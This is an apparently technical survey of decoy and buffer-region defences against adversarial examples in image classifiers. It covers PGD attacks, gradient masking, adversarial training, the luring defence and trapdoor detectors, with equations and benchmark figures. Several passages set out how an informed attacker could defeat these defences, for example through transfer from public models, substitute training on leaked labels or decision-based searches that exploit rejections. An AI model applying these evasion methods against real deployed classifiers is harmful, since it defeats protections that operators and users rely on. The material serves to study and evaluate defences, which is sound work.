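# Decoy models and buffer regions as defences against adversarial examples

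## Adversarial examples, and what a decoy or a buffer is meant to do

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it a wrong label. In the best-known example, which Goodfellow and Papernot use in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, an image classifier recognises a photograph of a panda but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after the attacker adds a small calculated perturbation.

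The defence with the best record so far trains the classifier on altered inputs until it labels most of them correctly. A smaller family of defences puts something between the attacker and the classifier's answers. Some use a decoy, which is either a second model or a feature planted in the classifier, to draw the attack away from inputs that would fool the classifier. Others use a buffer region, a zone of inputs between two classes that gets neither class's label, so that an attack has to cross it. The family has no agreed name, and each branch has either faced an attack designed for it or has gaps that nobody has tested.

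### How an attack follows the gradient

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If the model correctly labels an input x as class c, a changed input z is an adversarial example when a class other than c has the highest score at z, z is still a valid image, and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Researchers most often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, the customary budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

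An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so trying combinations at random is inefficient. The attacker instead uses the loss, a number that is small when the model is confident in the correct label and large when it is not. The gradient of the loss shows which direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The attacker changes the pixels in those directions and leaves alone the network's parameters, which engineers adjust during training to reduce the loss.

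The simplest version takes one step, moving every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where L is the loss, y the true label, α the step size and Π the projection back into the allowed set. In practice the attack runs like this:

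1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and move each pixel value by α in that direction. A common step size is 2/255.
4. Wherever a value has drifted further than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat, often for ten steps during training and for many more in a serious test.

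Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original picture, so the attack may change it to anything from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 105. If the gradient is positive at both of the next steps, the first takes the value to 107 and the second to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. The attack updates all 3,072 values this way at once, and the gradient for each value changes as the others move.

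PGD is not guaranteed to find an adversarial example where one exists, since the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, and none was exceptionally high. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from ordinary networks and networks trained on adversarial examples, and does not extend to a defence that distorts the gradient.

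### Attacks without the parameters

Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, but can get around the lack of a gradient in two ways.

In a transfer attack, the attacker sends chosen inputs to the target, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute model to reproduce them. The attacker can read the substitute's parameters, so they can run PGD on it as usual and submit the resulting images to the target. Goodfellow and Papernot note that the target very often misclassifies these images too. An attacker who knows the target's rough architecture and training data may not need its labels.

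The other is the query attack, which works on the target directly. Square Attack, a widely used example, is a random search. It tries a change within the budget, sends the altered image, and keeps the change if the score of the true class falls. Another method, SPSA, estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input in random directions and comparing the outputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used 16 or 32 such samples for each estimate.

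Attackers with less access normally do less damage. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. If an attack with less information does more damage than a white-box attack, something is wrong with the white-box test.

### What the attacker knows about the defence

Attackers differ in their knowledge of the defence as well as in their access to parameters. An attacker who knows nothing of the defence may attack as if the classifier were undefended. A better-informed attacker knows the method, perhaps from a published paper, but not its secrets, such as the parameters of a hidden model or the random choices made in training. This attacker can build a private copy of the whole defence and practise on it. The best-informed attacker knows the method and every parameter, and can compute gradients through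 all parts of the system.

A defence that works only against an attacker who does not know about it fails once the method becomes public. The middle level of attacker knowledge matters particularly for decoys, because many of them depend on keeping one model from the attacker. Testing these decoys against an attacker who lacks that model is fair, as long as the attacker has everything else.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of how the defence works. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) attributes the failure of the defence strategies its researchers had tested to a lack of adaptiveness, because each blocked one kind of attack but left another open to an attacker who knew about the defence. An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or only because the search missed it. The defender wants to claim that none exists,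 but when the failed attack was written for some other model, there is little reason to rule out a missed example.

### Gradient masking

The most common reason a search misses adversarial examples is gradient masking. A model masks its gradient when the gradient's direction doesn't help find the nearest adversarial examples, although they still exist. Goodfellow and Papernot explain this with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier that outputs probabilities is changed to output only the most likely class. A tiny change to the image now doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it. An attacker can get around the masking by training a smooth substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting images against the original.

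Masking can also happen by accident. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model whose class scores were so large that, after rounding, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Researchers have several checks for masking:

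- Compare attacks with and without gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it, and found one that did well against gradients computed through the defence but whose robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under attacks that used a stand-in for the compression step.
- Remove the budget. An attacker who may change every pixel to anything should bring accuracy to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in elections, one iterative attack with an unlimited budget still left a network at 16%, so the attack was failing to use the freedom it had.
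- Plant an answer. The tester rebuilds the last layer of the model so that an adversarial example is certain to exist near every input, then sees whether the attack finds it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence that adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with an unusual voting rule. The defence's original evaluation passed the planted-answer check in only 60% of cases. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defence scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, the standard test suite, and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the voting rule with a simple average, attacked that easier model and transferred the images to the real one, which lowered the score to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many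 random draws of the noise lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

None of these techniques was new. The attackers' contribution was to identify which part of the defence blocked the gradient and find a way round it. The figures come from only 100 test images, but that hardly matters for a fall of fifty points. The case also shows that attacks need checking as well as defences. The defence's own author found a bug in the first version of the attack that had produced perturbations larger than the budget.

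### Adversarial training and the present scores

Adversarial training is the standard against which any new defence is judged. At each training step, the defender runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters so that the network gives the altered images their original labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss over the allowed perturbations and the defender chooses parameters to minimise that maximum. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a training iteration with the customary ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as accuracy on attacked test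 images peaking early and then falling as training continues.

Comparing such models requires a common test, because weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for one training method under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point found so far; one of them uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack nearly always gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the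 difference was more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack's designers offered it as a minimal test for new defences, and what happened to the voting defence shows why it can be no more than that. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* describes RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. The leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it accepts because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. An AutoAttack score is therefore at best a starting point for evaluating a defence with a decoy or a reject option.

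| CIFAR-10 model, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, as listed by RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The bottom row is still the record in the catalogue that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed in July 2026. That catalogue holds 98 CIFAR-10 models at this budget, none published after 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) introduced a step, added after adversarial training, that replaces an internal feature of the network with its average wherever the two are close. This flattens the gradient there, and the paper acknowledges that the method masks the gradient. It also reports an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the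 change, on a much smaller network, in which most of the gain survived (53.56%, against 51.56% without MeanSparse), and a gain under Square Attack. The record-holding network has not been tested with the same adaptive attack, so 73.71%, from adversarial training alone, seems the safer figure for comparing other defences.

These scores can probably improve less than their distance from 100% suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images and predict that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes had made the original label a bad fit.

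Robust models' lower accuracy on unaltered images is easier to overlook. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, 12 percentage points more than the average robust model and about 6 more than the most robust one. Part of the gap comes from differences in architecture, but it still averages 7.6 points when architectures are matched. Much of the appeal of decoys and buffers is that they might stop attacks by other means while keeping an ordinary classifier's accuracy.

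### Changing the distance or the direction

A buffer region changes the distance an attack must move an input, while a decoy affects the direction of the move. Both effects are easiest to see when every input is a single number, with class A to the right of 0 and class B to the left. If an attacker has a budget of 0.5, meaning they can move an input by at most that much, they can attack an input at 0.45, in class A, by moving it left to −0.05, where the model outputs B.

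If the model instead rejects every input from −0.4 to 0.4, giving it the null label ⊥ rather than a class, the attacker must move the input past −0.4 to get the label B. That takes a move of more than 0.85, which exceeds the attacker's budget, so the attack fails. Rejection also lowers clean accuracy, because an unperturbed input at 0.3 that used to get the correct label now gets ⊥, which counts as an error.

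The band need only extend half the attacker's budget on either side of the boundary. If it extends a distance b on each side, any input the model still accepts lies more than b from the boundary, so an attacker must move it by more than 2b to have it accepted as the other class. In the example, a band from −0.25 to 0.25 already protects every accepted input. The wider band also rejects the clean inputs between 0.25 and 0.4 on each side, without adding any safety at this budget. Whether the protection is worth the loss of clean inputs depends on how many of them lie near the boundary.

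The attacker can still push the input from 0.45 to 0.4 and have it rejected. This may be harmless if the system passes doubtful cases to a person, but serious if it has to act at once. There is also only one route from A to B along a line, whereas there are a great many between images, so a buffer that a network has learned from examples may be wide along the routes its designer tried and thin along others. An attack that only tries to move the input away from its true label will tend to stop inside the buffer, where the model rejects the input and the tester records a success for the defence. The adaptive attack aims for a particular wrong class and treats ⊥ as another label to avoid.

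A decoy does not change how far inputs are from the protected model's boundaries. Suppose the attacker cannot read the protected model and works from a decoy whose boundary lies at 0.8, with A to its left and B to its right. The decoy's gradient points right, so the attacker moves the input from 0.45 to just past 0.8, where the decoy outputs B but the protected model still outputs A. However, the protected model mislabels the point −0.05, which is also within the budget, so an attacker who tries the other direction succeeds with one query. An input with thousands of pixel values has far too many directions to try one by one, and the decoy may hold off a careless attacker for a long time. An attacker can search for the right direction systematically with a substitute model or a query attack, much as in the thought experiment about hidden probabilities. A decoy's protection therefore depends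 on how much the attacker can learn about the protected model by querying it or training a copy.

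## A decoy network placed in front of a hidden model: the luring defence

The luring defence builds its decoy from the protected model itself. In *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*, Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre (2020) take a trained classifier, M, and freeze its parameters. They place a second network, P, in front of it. P turns each image into another image of the same size, which M then classifies, so the public system is T(x) = M(P(x)). The defender also keeps M as a separate model that receives the original image directly and that outsiders cannot access.

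The designers train P so that T gives the same class as M on ordinary images, a property they call prediction neutrality, but a different class on adversarial examples built against T. Ideally, M still classifies those examples correctly. They assume the attacker can send images to T and read its class scores but doesn't have the parameters of T or M.

M never changes, so a defender can add P to a classifier that is already in use. The defender doesn't need labelled images either, because M's predictions serve as labels.

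### The luring loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. For a given image x, let α be the class with M's highest score and β the class with M's second highest. Let c be the strongest rival of α in T, which may be a different class from β. Writing Tᵢ(x) for T's score for class i, the loss is

L(x) = −λ · ( T_α(x) − T_β(x) ) + max( 0, T_c(x) − T_α(x) )

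and training adjusts P to make it small. The part multiplied by λ rewards a wide gap in T between M's favourite class and M's runner-up. The max term enforces prediction neutrality. It is zero as long as α has the highest score in T, and becomes a penalty when some other class overtakes it. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose M scores a photograph 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, so α is cat and β is dog. Early in training, T scores the same photograph 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 4 for ship. With λ = 0.1, the loss is −0.3. If a change to P lowers T's dog score to 0, the loss falls to −0.5, which is an improvement. If the change also raises the ship score to 6, T gives the wrong class, the max term adds 1, and the loss rises to 0.5. With λ = 1, the same faulty change would lower the loss from −3 to −4, so too large a λ favours a wider gap over neutrality.

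Training P takes these steps:

1. Take a batch of images, without labels.
2. Run M on each image and record α and β.
3. Pass the same images through P and then M, and read T's scores.
4. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to P's parameters, working back through M.
5. Update P, leave M as it is, and repeat.

After training, T and M both classify the photograph as a cat but rank the other classes differently. Dog is the easiest mistake to induce in M, since it trails cat by only 2 points. In T, dog ranks last and ship is the easiest mistake. An attack that follows T's gradient will tend to push the image towards ship, which trails cat by 5 points in M.

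The procedure uses no adversarial examples, and no part of the loss measures whether an attack on T also fools M. The designers change the order of the classes on clean images and expect this to produce different weaknesses.

### Why an attack on T should miss M

Their reason for expecting this comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who attribute adversarial examples to patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. In their framework a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

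E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust as well if the agreement survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues found that such features are widespread in standard data sets and that people cannot make sense of them. Networks trained for the same task tend to learn the same non-robust features, which would explain why an image that fools one network often fools another.

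Every feature that T uses has the form f∘P, where f is a feature of M. In the conference version of the work, *Luring Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2021) argue that an attack on T reverses a non-robust feature f∘P, and that the outcome for M depends on f. If f is robust in M, the attack fails against M. For example, f might respond to the outline of an animal, while P has learned to draw that outline according to a faint texture in the original image. Changing the texture alters the outline that M receives through P, but the original outline remains when M receives the image directly.

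If f is non-robust in M, some small perturbation will reverse it. But a perturbation that reverses f after P has altered the image need not reverse f on the original image, so the attack may or may not transfer. The argument doesn't determine how often it will.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the features account. It reports that non-robust features are useful only within one style of training, such as learning from labels or learning by comparing pairs of images, and that attacks transfer poorly from one style to another. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) lists other explanations of transfer, including that different networks draw similar boundaries between classes. These accounts have similar implications for luring, because on all of them an attack transfers when its source resembles the target in the relevant way.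 P makes T resemble M poorly in that way, but does not change how closely M resembles every other network trained on the same labelled images.

### Two uses and two measures

Bernhard and colleagues propose two ways of using the pair. In one, T is open to the public and M runs in a separate system that the attacker wants to fool but cannot query. The attacker crafts adversarial images using T and then sends them to M. The relevant measure is AC_M, the share of attacked images that M still labels correctly.

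The other use runs both models on every input and compares them. If they agree, the system returns the class; if they differ, it returns the null label ⊥. The measure for this use is the detection adversarial accuracy, or DAC. For an attacked image x′ with true label y, it is

DAC = share of images for which M(x′) = y or T(x′) ≠ M(x′)

DAC is never lower than AC_M, because it also counts the images on which M is wrong but differs from T. It is easy to misread because when an attack fools T but not M, the comparing system returns ⊥ instead of M's correct answer. In a test where the attack fools T on every image, a DAC of 70% means that the system labelled no images correctly, since it rejected 70% of them and gave a wrong class for the rest.

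### Results on house numbers, small photographs and ImageNet

The designers tested the defence on 1,000 images per data set. Two attacks need only T's outputs. SPSA uses them to estimate the gradient, and ECO uses the class scores to guide a search. The designers also ran four gradient attacks tuned for transfer and reported the best result as MIM-W. These attacks use T's true gradient, which a black-box attacker would not have. The designers included them as a stricter test and a stand-in for better gradient-free attacks that might appear later.

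Any network placed in front of M might make attacks transfer less well, whatever its training loss. To separate this effect from that of the luring loss, Bernhard and colleagues built three control networks. Stack has the same structure as T, but they trained all of it together in the ordinary way. In Auto, P is an autoencoder, a network that learns only to reproduce its input. In C_E, P learns to make T's class probabilities match M's. C_E is the closest comparison because, like the luring defence, it keeps M frozen and trains P for agreement on clean images, but its loss doesn't reward reordering the classes.

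The table gives the SVHN results from the slides of the conference version. SVHN is a set of photographs of house-number digits. Each cell shows AC_M and then DAC, in per cent. The budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1 and correspond to about 8, 15 and 20 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | ε | Stack | Auto | C_E | Luring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 0.03 | 54 / 56 | 37 / 38 | 67 / 68 | 96 / 97 |
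| SPSA | 0.06 | 21 / 24 | 10 / 11 | 37 / 42 | 96 / 96 |
| SPSA | 0.08 | 13 / 15 | 6 / 6 | 23 / 28 | 94 / 96 |
| ECO | 0.03 | 42 / 44 | 48 / 49 | 66 / 68 | 97 / 98 |
| ECO | 0.06 | 11 / 12 | 9 / 11 | 35 / 39 | 86 / 88 |
| ECO | 0.08 | 3 / 7 | 9 / 9 | 29 / 32 | 84 / 86 |
| MIM-W | 0.03 | 32 / 35 | 20 / 21 | 41 / 45 | 81 / 87 |
| MIM-W | 0.06 | 6 / 9 | 3 / 5 | 10 / 18 | 58 / 71 |
| MIM-W | 0.08 | 3 / 6 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 13 | 48 / 67 |

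The luring effect on this data set is large, and it comes from the loss. At a budget of 0.06, M still classifies 58% of images correctly under the best transfer attack when the decoy is a luring network, compared with 10% when the decoy is C_E. The attacks were strong enough to fool T, whose accuracy was at most 20% in every luring test and usually close to zero, so they were finding adversarial examples for T that didn't work on M.

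The results also depend heavily on the attack. At the largest budget, M keeps 94% under SPSA but 48% under the gradient attacks, although all of them work from the same decoy. Testing with SPSA alone would have made luring look nearly perfect.

The protection is much weaker on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.03, slightly below the customary 8/255, Bernhard and colleagues report that M classifies 30% of the attacked images correctly. M is wrong on another 9% but disagrees with T, so the comparison catches them, giving a DAC of 39%. On the other 61%, both models give the same wrong class and the attack goes undetected. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on these shares is about three percentage points, far too small to change this conclusion. These figures are for the attack that the defence was built to mislead, in which the attacker follows the decoy as intended.

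The results follow the same pattern on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in many more classes. The protected model was MobileNetV2, a compact network. At a budget of 4/255, the conference slides give the luring defence an AC_M of 40% and a DAC of 55%, compared with 23% and 35% for C_E. At 6/255, the figures fall to 18% and 33% for luring and to 8% and 18% for C_E. The luring loss still roughly doubles the share of images that M classifies correctly, but at the larger budget two-thirds of the attacked images fool both models.

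### The cost on clean images

Comparing two models also rejects some clean inputs. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, M alone has an accuracy of 89.3%, while T and M agree on the correct label for 82.2%, which is the system's clean accuracy if rejections count as errors. The remaining 7.1% of images are ones that M labels correctly but the system would reject because T gives a different label.

This loss is large compared with what the comparison adds. A defender who can act on M's answers without showing them to anyone can use M alone, which handles 30% of the attacked images and 89.3% of the clean ones. Rejecting disagreements raises the figure for attacked images by 9 points and lowers the figure for clean images by about 7. If a needless rejection is as bad as a wrong answer, rejecting disagreements helps overall only when more than about 44% of all inputs are attacks. The threshold is lower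 where a wrong answer does much more harm than a rejection, as in a medical system that can refer doubtful cases to a doctor.

Keeping M in a separate system avoids this drawback. M still labels clean images exactly as before, so only users of the public T notice any loss.

### An attacker who ignores the decoy

Bernhard and colleagues claim that knowing how luring works does not help an attacker. They concede that the defence fails under white-box access or if M is exposed.

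A white-box attacker, who has T's parameters, can remove P and run PGD on M directly, because M is the last part of T. This matters for a classifier inside a device that the attacker can buy and take apart, and the designers name embedded systems as one of the intended settings.

In their broader claim, they assume that an attacker without the parameters must work from T. A transfer attack needs a source network, but the attacker can get one from someone other than the defender. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, examined an attacker who only downloads models that others have published for the same task, trains nothing and barely queries the target. They ran 11 attack algorithms on each of 24 public models, which gave 264 transfer attacks for each data set. The most successful one reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 96.3% on clean images to 0.0%.

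The hidden M in the CIFAR-10 tests is also an ordinary network, and P does not change M's response to the original image. An attacker who knows about luring can therefore ignore T and start from public models. Nobody has run this attack on the luring defence, and the worst of 264 attacks is a severe standard, but no feature of the defence would make M resist the attack better than any other undefended classifier.

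An attacker facing the luring defence needs some skill to choose among the public models, because T is one of the bad sources for a transfer attack. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) shows that a transfer attack from a randomly chosen source can do far worse than a query attack, and offers a method for finding a good source.

An attacker can also train a substitute model, using T only to label the data. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, call this an adaptive black-box attack. Their attacker starts with part or all of the defender's training data, or generates similar images if little of it is available. The attacker then replaces the original labels with the defended system's outputs and trains the substitute on the relabelled data.

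Prediction neutrality makes luring especially vulnerable to an attacker who trains a substitute model on T's labels. The defender needs T to agree with M on ordinary images, so T's labels for those images are a good approximation to M's. P distorts T's gradient and the order of the losing classes, neither of which appears in the labels. A careful attacker would ignore T's scores, since a substitute trained on them might also copy the misleading order.

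Mahmood and colleagues ran the attack on nine other defences, and seven of them improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points. The luring paper doesn't include this test, but it has a similar control that uses Stack, an ordinarily trained network with the same structure as T. On SVHN, M classified 32%, 6% and 3% of images correctly at the three budgets under gradient attacks built on Stack, compared with 81%, 58% and 48% under attacks built on the luring network. By these figures, an attacker who used an ordinary network instead of T would regain most of the success that luring had prevented.

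An outsider's substitute would probably do somewhat worse than Stack, because the outsider has to guess the architecture, and *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* cites evidence that attacks transfer best between similar architectures. The Stack figures also don't show how well the comparing system would do, because their DAC compares M with Stack. A real system would compare M with the luring T, which might disagree with M on many images produced with the substitute.

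The attacker can respond to this comparison too, by attacking the substitute and T together to find one perturbation that moves both to the same wrong class. The attacker can query T for its scores and use the substitute in place of M. Trying this attack is the most important experiment for testing the claim about adaptive attackers, because it would show whether the comparison adds any protection against an informed attacker.

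### What a visible rejection gives away

Another difficulty with the comparing system is that its output reveals information about M. When it returns a class, T and M have both predicted that class, so the attacker learns M's output for that input. When it returns ⊥, M's output differs from T's, so an attacker who can also query T alone can rule out one class for M. If there are only two classes, this identifies M's output.

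The system therefore exposes M's decisions, though not its parameters, to anyone who can see its output. This improves the substitute attack, because an attacker who keeps only the accepted images gets a training set with M's exact labels. The attacker can also extend this set to altered images, where T's own labels would have been misleading.

It also permits a direct search that needs no substitute. Decision-based attacks, which Mahmood and colleagues describe, use only the returned class and locate the boundary between classes by repeated halving. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a cat to be accepted as a dog. They start with a real picture of a dog that the system accepts and blend it step by step with the cat. If the blend still returns "dog", they move closer to the cat; if it returns ⊥ or "cat", they move back. They then search along the edge of the accepted region for a point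 nearer the original cat. Every blend that returns "dog" has fooled both models. The attacker uses the rejections to guide the search and never needs T's gradient.

Bernhard and colleagues' query attacks did not do this. SPSA used only T's scores, so it had no information about which images M would accept. Their figures measure how often an attack on T happens to pass the comparison, which is an easier test for the defence than an attack designed to pass it.

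The number of queries such a search would need is unknown. Sitawarin and colleagues give some indication of how fast query attacks work. They ran Square Attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that returned its scores, and accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 36.6% after 100 queries per image and to 0.2% after 1,000. The comparing system shows only the class, and attacks that see only the class generally need more queries. The search might also need more queries if the region that both models label as "dog" is awkwardly shaped or far from most cat images.

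A defender can reduce the leak by always showing T's answer and recording any disagreement privately, perhaps for a person to examine later. This protects M only if nothing the attacker can observe depends on the private record. If a blocked payment or a locked account follows every disagreement, the attacker can infer the disagreement from that. Limiting the number of queries and monitoring for long runs of nearly identical images would help against the search, but much less against the collection of labels for ordinary images, and not at all against attacks from public models.

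### Luring with adversarial training, and later work

Bernhard and colleagues also combined luring with adversarial training, using a network trained on attacked images as M. This is reasonable because the two methods work in different ways and P fits any classifier. However, they do not report how well the same M resists transfer attacks without the luring network, so the contribution of luring to the combined result is unknown.

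The missing baseline is likely to be high. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained network against transfer attacks built on a separate network with different starting parameters. *ME-Net* (2019) lists accuracies between 64.2% and 78.7% for that defence under three kinds of black-box attack on CIFAR-10. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) found that every adversarially trained model it tested did better against transferred attacks than against white-box ones, even when the transferred attacks came from a much larger network. In Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison, the best adversarially trained network of the architecture they used had a clean accuracy of 85.3% and kept 68.8% accuracy under the strongest of the 264 transfer attacks.

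Both figures are better than luring's on an ordinary M, which had a DAC of 39% and a clean accuracy of 82.2% with rejections counted. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but the gap is wide, and the adversarially trained network used neither a hidden model nor a reject option. We also can't infer the baseline from the tests on ordinary networks. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue in *RobustBlack* that researchers have mostly measured black-box attacks against weak defences, and that conclusions about transfer from those tests do not hold for stronger models.

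A defender worried only about transfer attacks could instead use PubDef, proposed by Sitawarin and colleagues, which trains a single network on attacks prepared in advance from four public models. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.1% on clean images and 88.6% under the strongest of the 264 attacks. PGD with full access to the parameters reduces its accuracy to 0%, and its designers accept that a determined attacker could train a private substitute, possibly by using the target to label the data. PubDef therefore shares luring's main weaknesses, but it withstands attacks from public models, whereas luring has never been tested against them.

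The luring paper also compares its method with trapdoored models, in which the defender plants a weakness that attracts attacks so that a detector can recognise them. The comparison can't establish which is safer against an informed attacker. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), the trapdoor's designers reported that attacks they developed with an outside collaborator to target their design weakened it, but luring has had no similar examination.

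Neither an independent attack on luring nor an extension of it appears to have been published since the paper's last revision in March 2021. The conference slides listed as future work a version that would withstand partial or full access to the parameters, but Bernhard's list of publications shows no sequel. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a review of honeypot defences in machine learning, does not mention luring, but this proves little because the review is mainly about model theft. The only measurements of luring are still those its designers made, using attacks guided by T.

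## Weaknesses planted to attract the attack: trapdoors and attractors

The luring defence fails once an attacker has the parameters of its decoy. A trapdoor is meant to keep working even then. *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, by Shan, Wenger and colleagues, proposes trapdoors and puts the decoy inside the protected model. The defender trains the model to give a particular wrong label whenever a certain faint pattern appears in an image. An attack that follows the gradient should then find this planted weakness before it finds a natural one. When it does, the network's internal response to the attacked image resembles its response to the pattern, and a detector that checks for this resemblance rejects the image.

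Trapdoors don't make the classifier itself more robust, so the protection depends entirely on whether the detector recognises the attacks that fool the classifier. With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks the designers ran on trapdoored models succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on ordinary models.

### How the defender plants a trapdoor

The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone who can tamper with the training data teaches a model to respond to a secret trigger. A defender who wants to catch attacks aimed at label t makes a trigger for t out of random pixel values and blends it faintly into ordinary images. If xᵢ is one pixel value of the image and δᵢ is the trigger's value at the same place, the blended value is

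x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) · xᵢ + mᵢ · δᵢ

The mask m is zero outside the trigger, so the image is unchanged there. Inside the trigger it is usually 0.1, so a pixel value of 100 under a trigger value of 250 becomes 115. Shan and colleagues used a 6 by 6 pixel square in the bottom right corner to defend a single label. To defend every label, they gave each one its own set of five scattered squares, most of them 3 by 3 pixels.

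Let F be the network, ℓ its loss and x + Δₜ an image containing t's trigger. The defender trains the network to minimise

ℓ( y, F(x) ) + λ · Σ ℓ( t, F(x + Δₜ) )

where y is the true label and the sum runs over every other defended label. The part before the plus sign keeps ordinary images correctly labelled. The sum teaches the network to output t for any image containing t's trigger, and λ sets the balance. In the designers' experiments the triggers worked on at least 97% of images, even in a face-recognition network that held 1,283 of them.

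An attacker who wants the label t changes the image to lower the loss for t. In an ordinary network, the best change differs from image to image. The trapdoor adds one that works on almost any image, and training has made the loss for t very low once it is applied. The designers expect this to create a large new dip in the loss, which gradient descent should reach more easily than the natural ones.

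The attack doesn't have to reproduce the squares. With a budget of 8, an attacker can't move the pixel in the example from 100 to 115, but can still produce similar activations in the network with smaller changes spread over the whole image. The detector therefore examines the activations and ignores the pixels.

### The signature and the threshold

Just before it computes the class scores, the network holds a long vector of activations, g(x). After training, the defender averages this vector over many images that contain t's trigger:

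Sₜ = E[ g(x + Δₜ) ]

This average is the trapdoor's signature. The system then handles each incoming image as follows:

1. The network computes the activations g(x) and the predicted label t.
2. The detector computes the cosine similarity between g(x) and Sₜ, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold φₜ, the system returns the null label ⊥. Otherwise it returns t.

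The defender sets the threshold φₜ using clean images. For a false positive rate of 5%, the defender chooses φₜ so that 5% of clean images score above it. A higher threshold rejects fewer clean images but misses more attacks.

### What the proof assumes

Shan and colleagues support the design with two theorems. Both assume that adding t's trigger to any image makes the model label it t with probability at least 1 − μ. Under the first theorem, an altered image also gets the label t with at least that probability if the cosine similarity between its activations and those of the triggered image is close to 1. If the attacker's images come from a different distribution than the defender's, the second theorem gives a lower bound of 1 − (μ + ρ), where ρ is the most that the two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any event.

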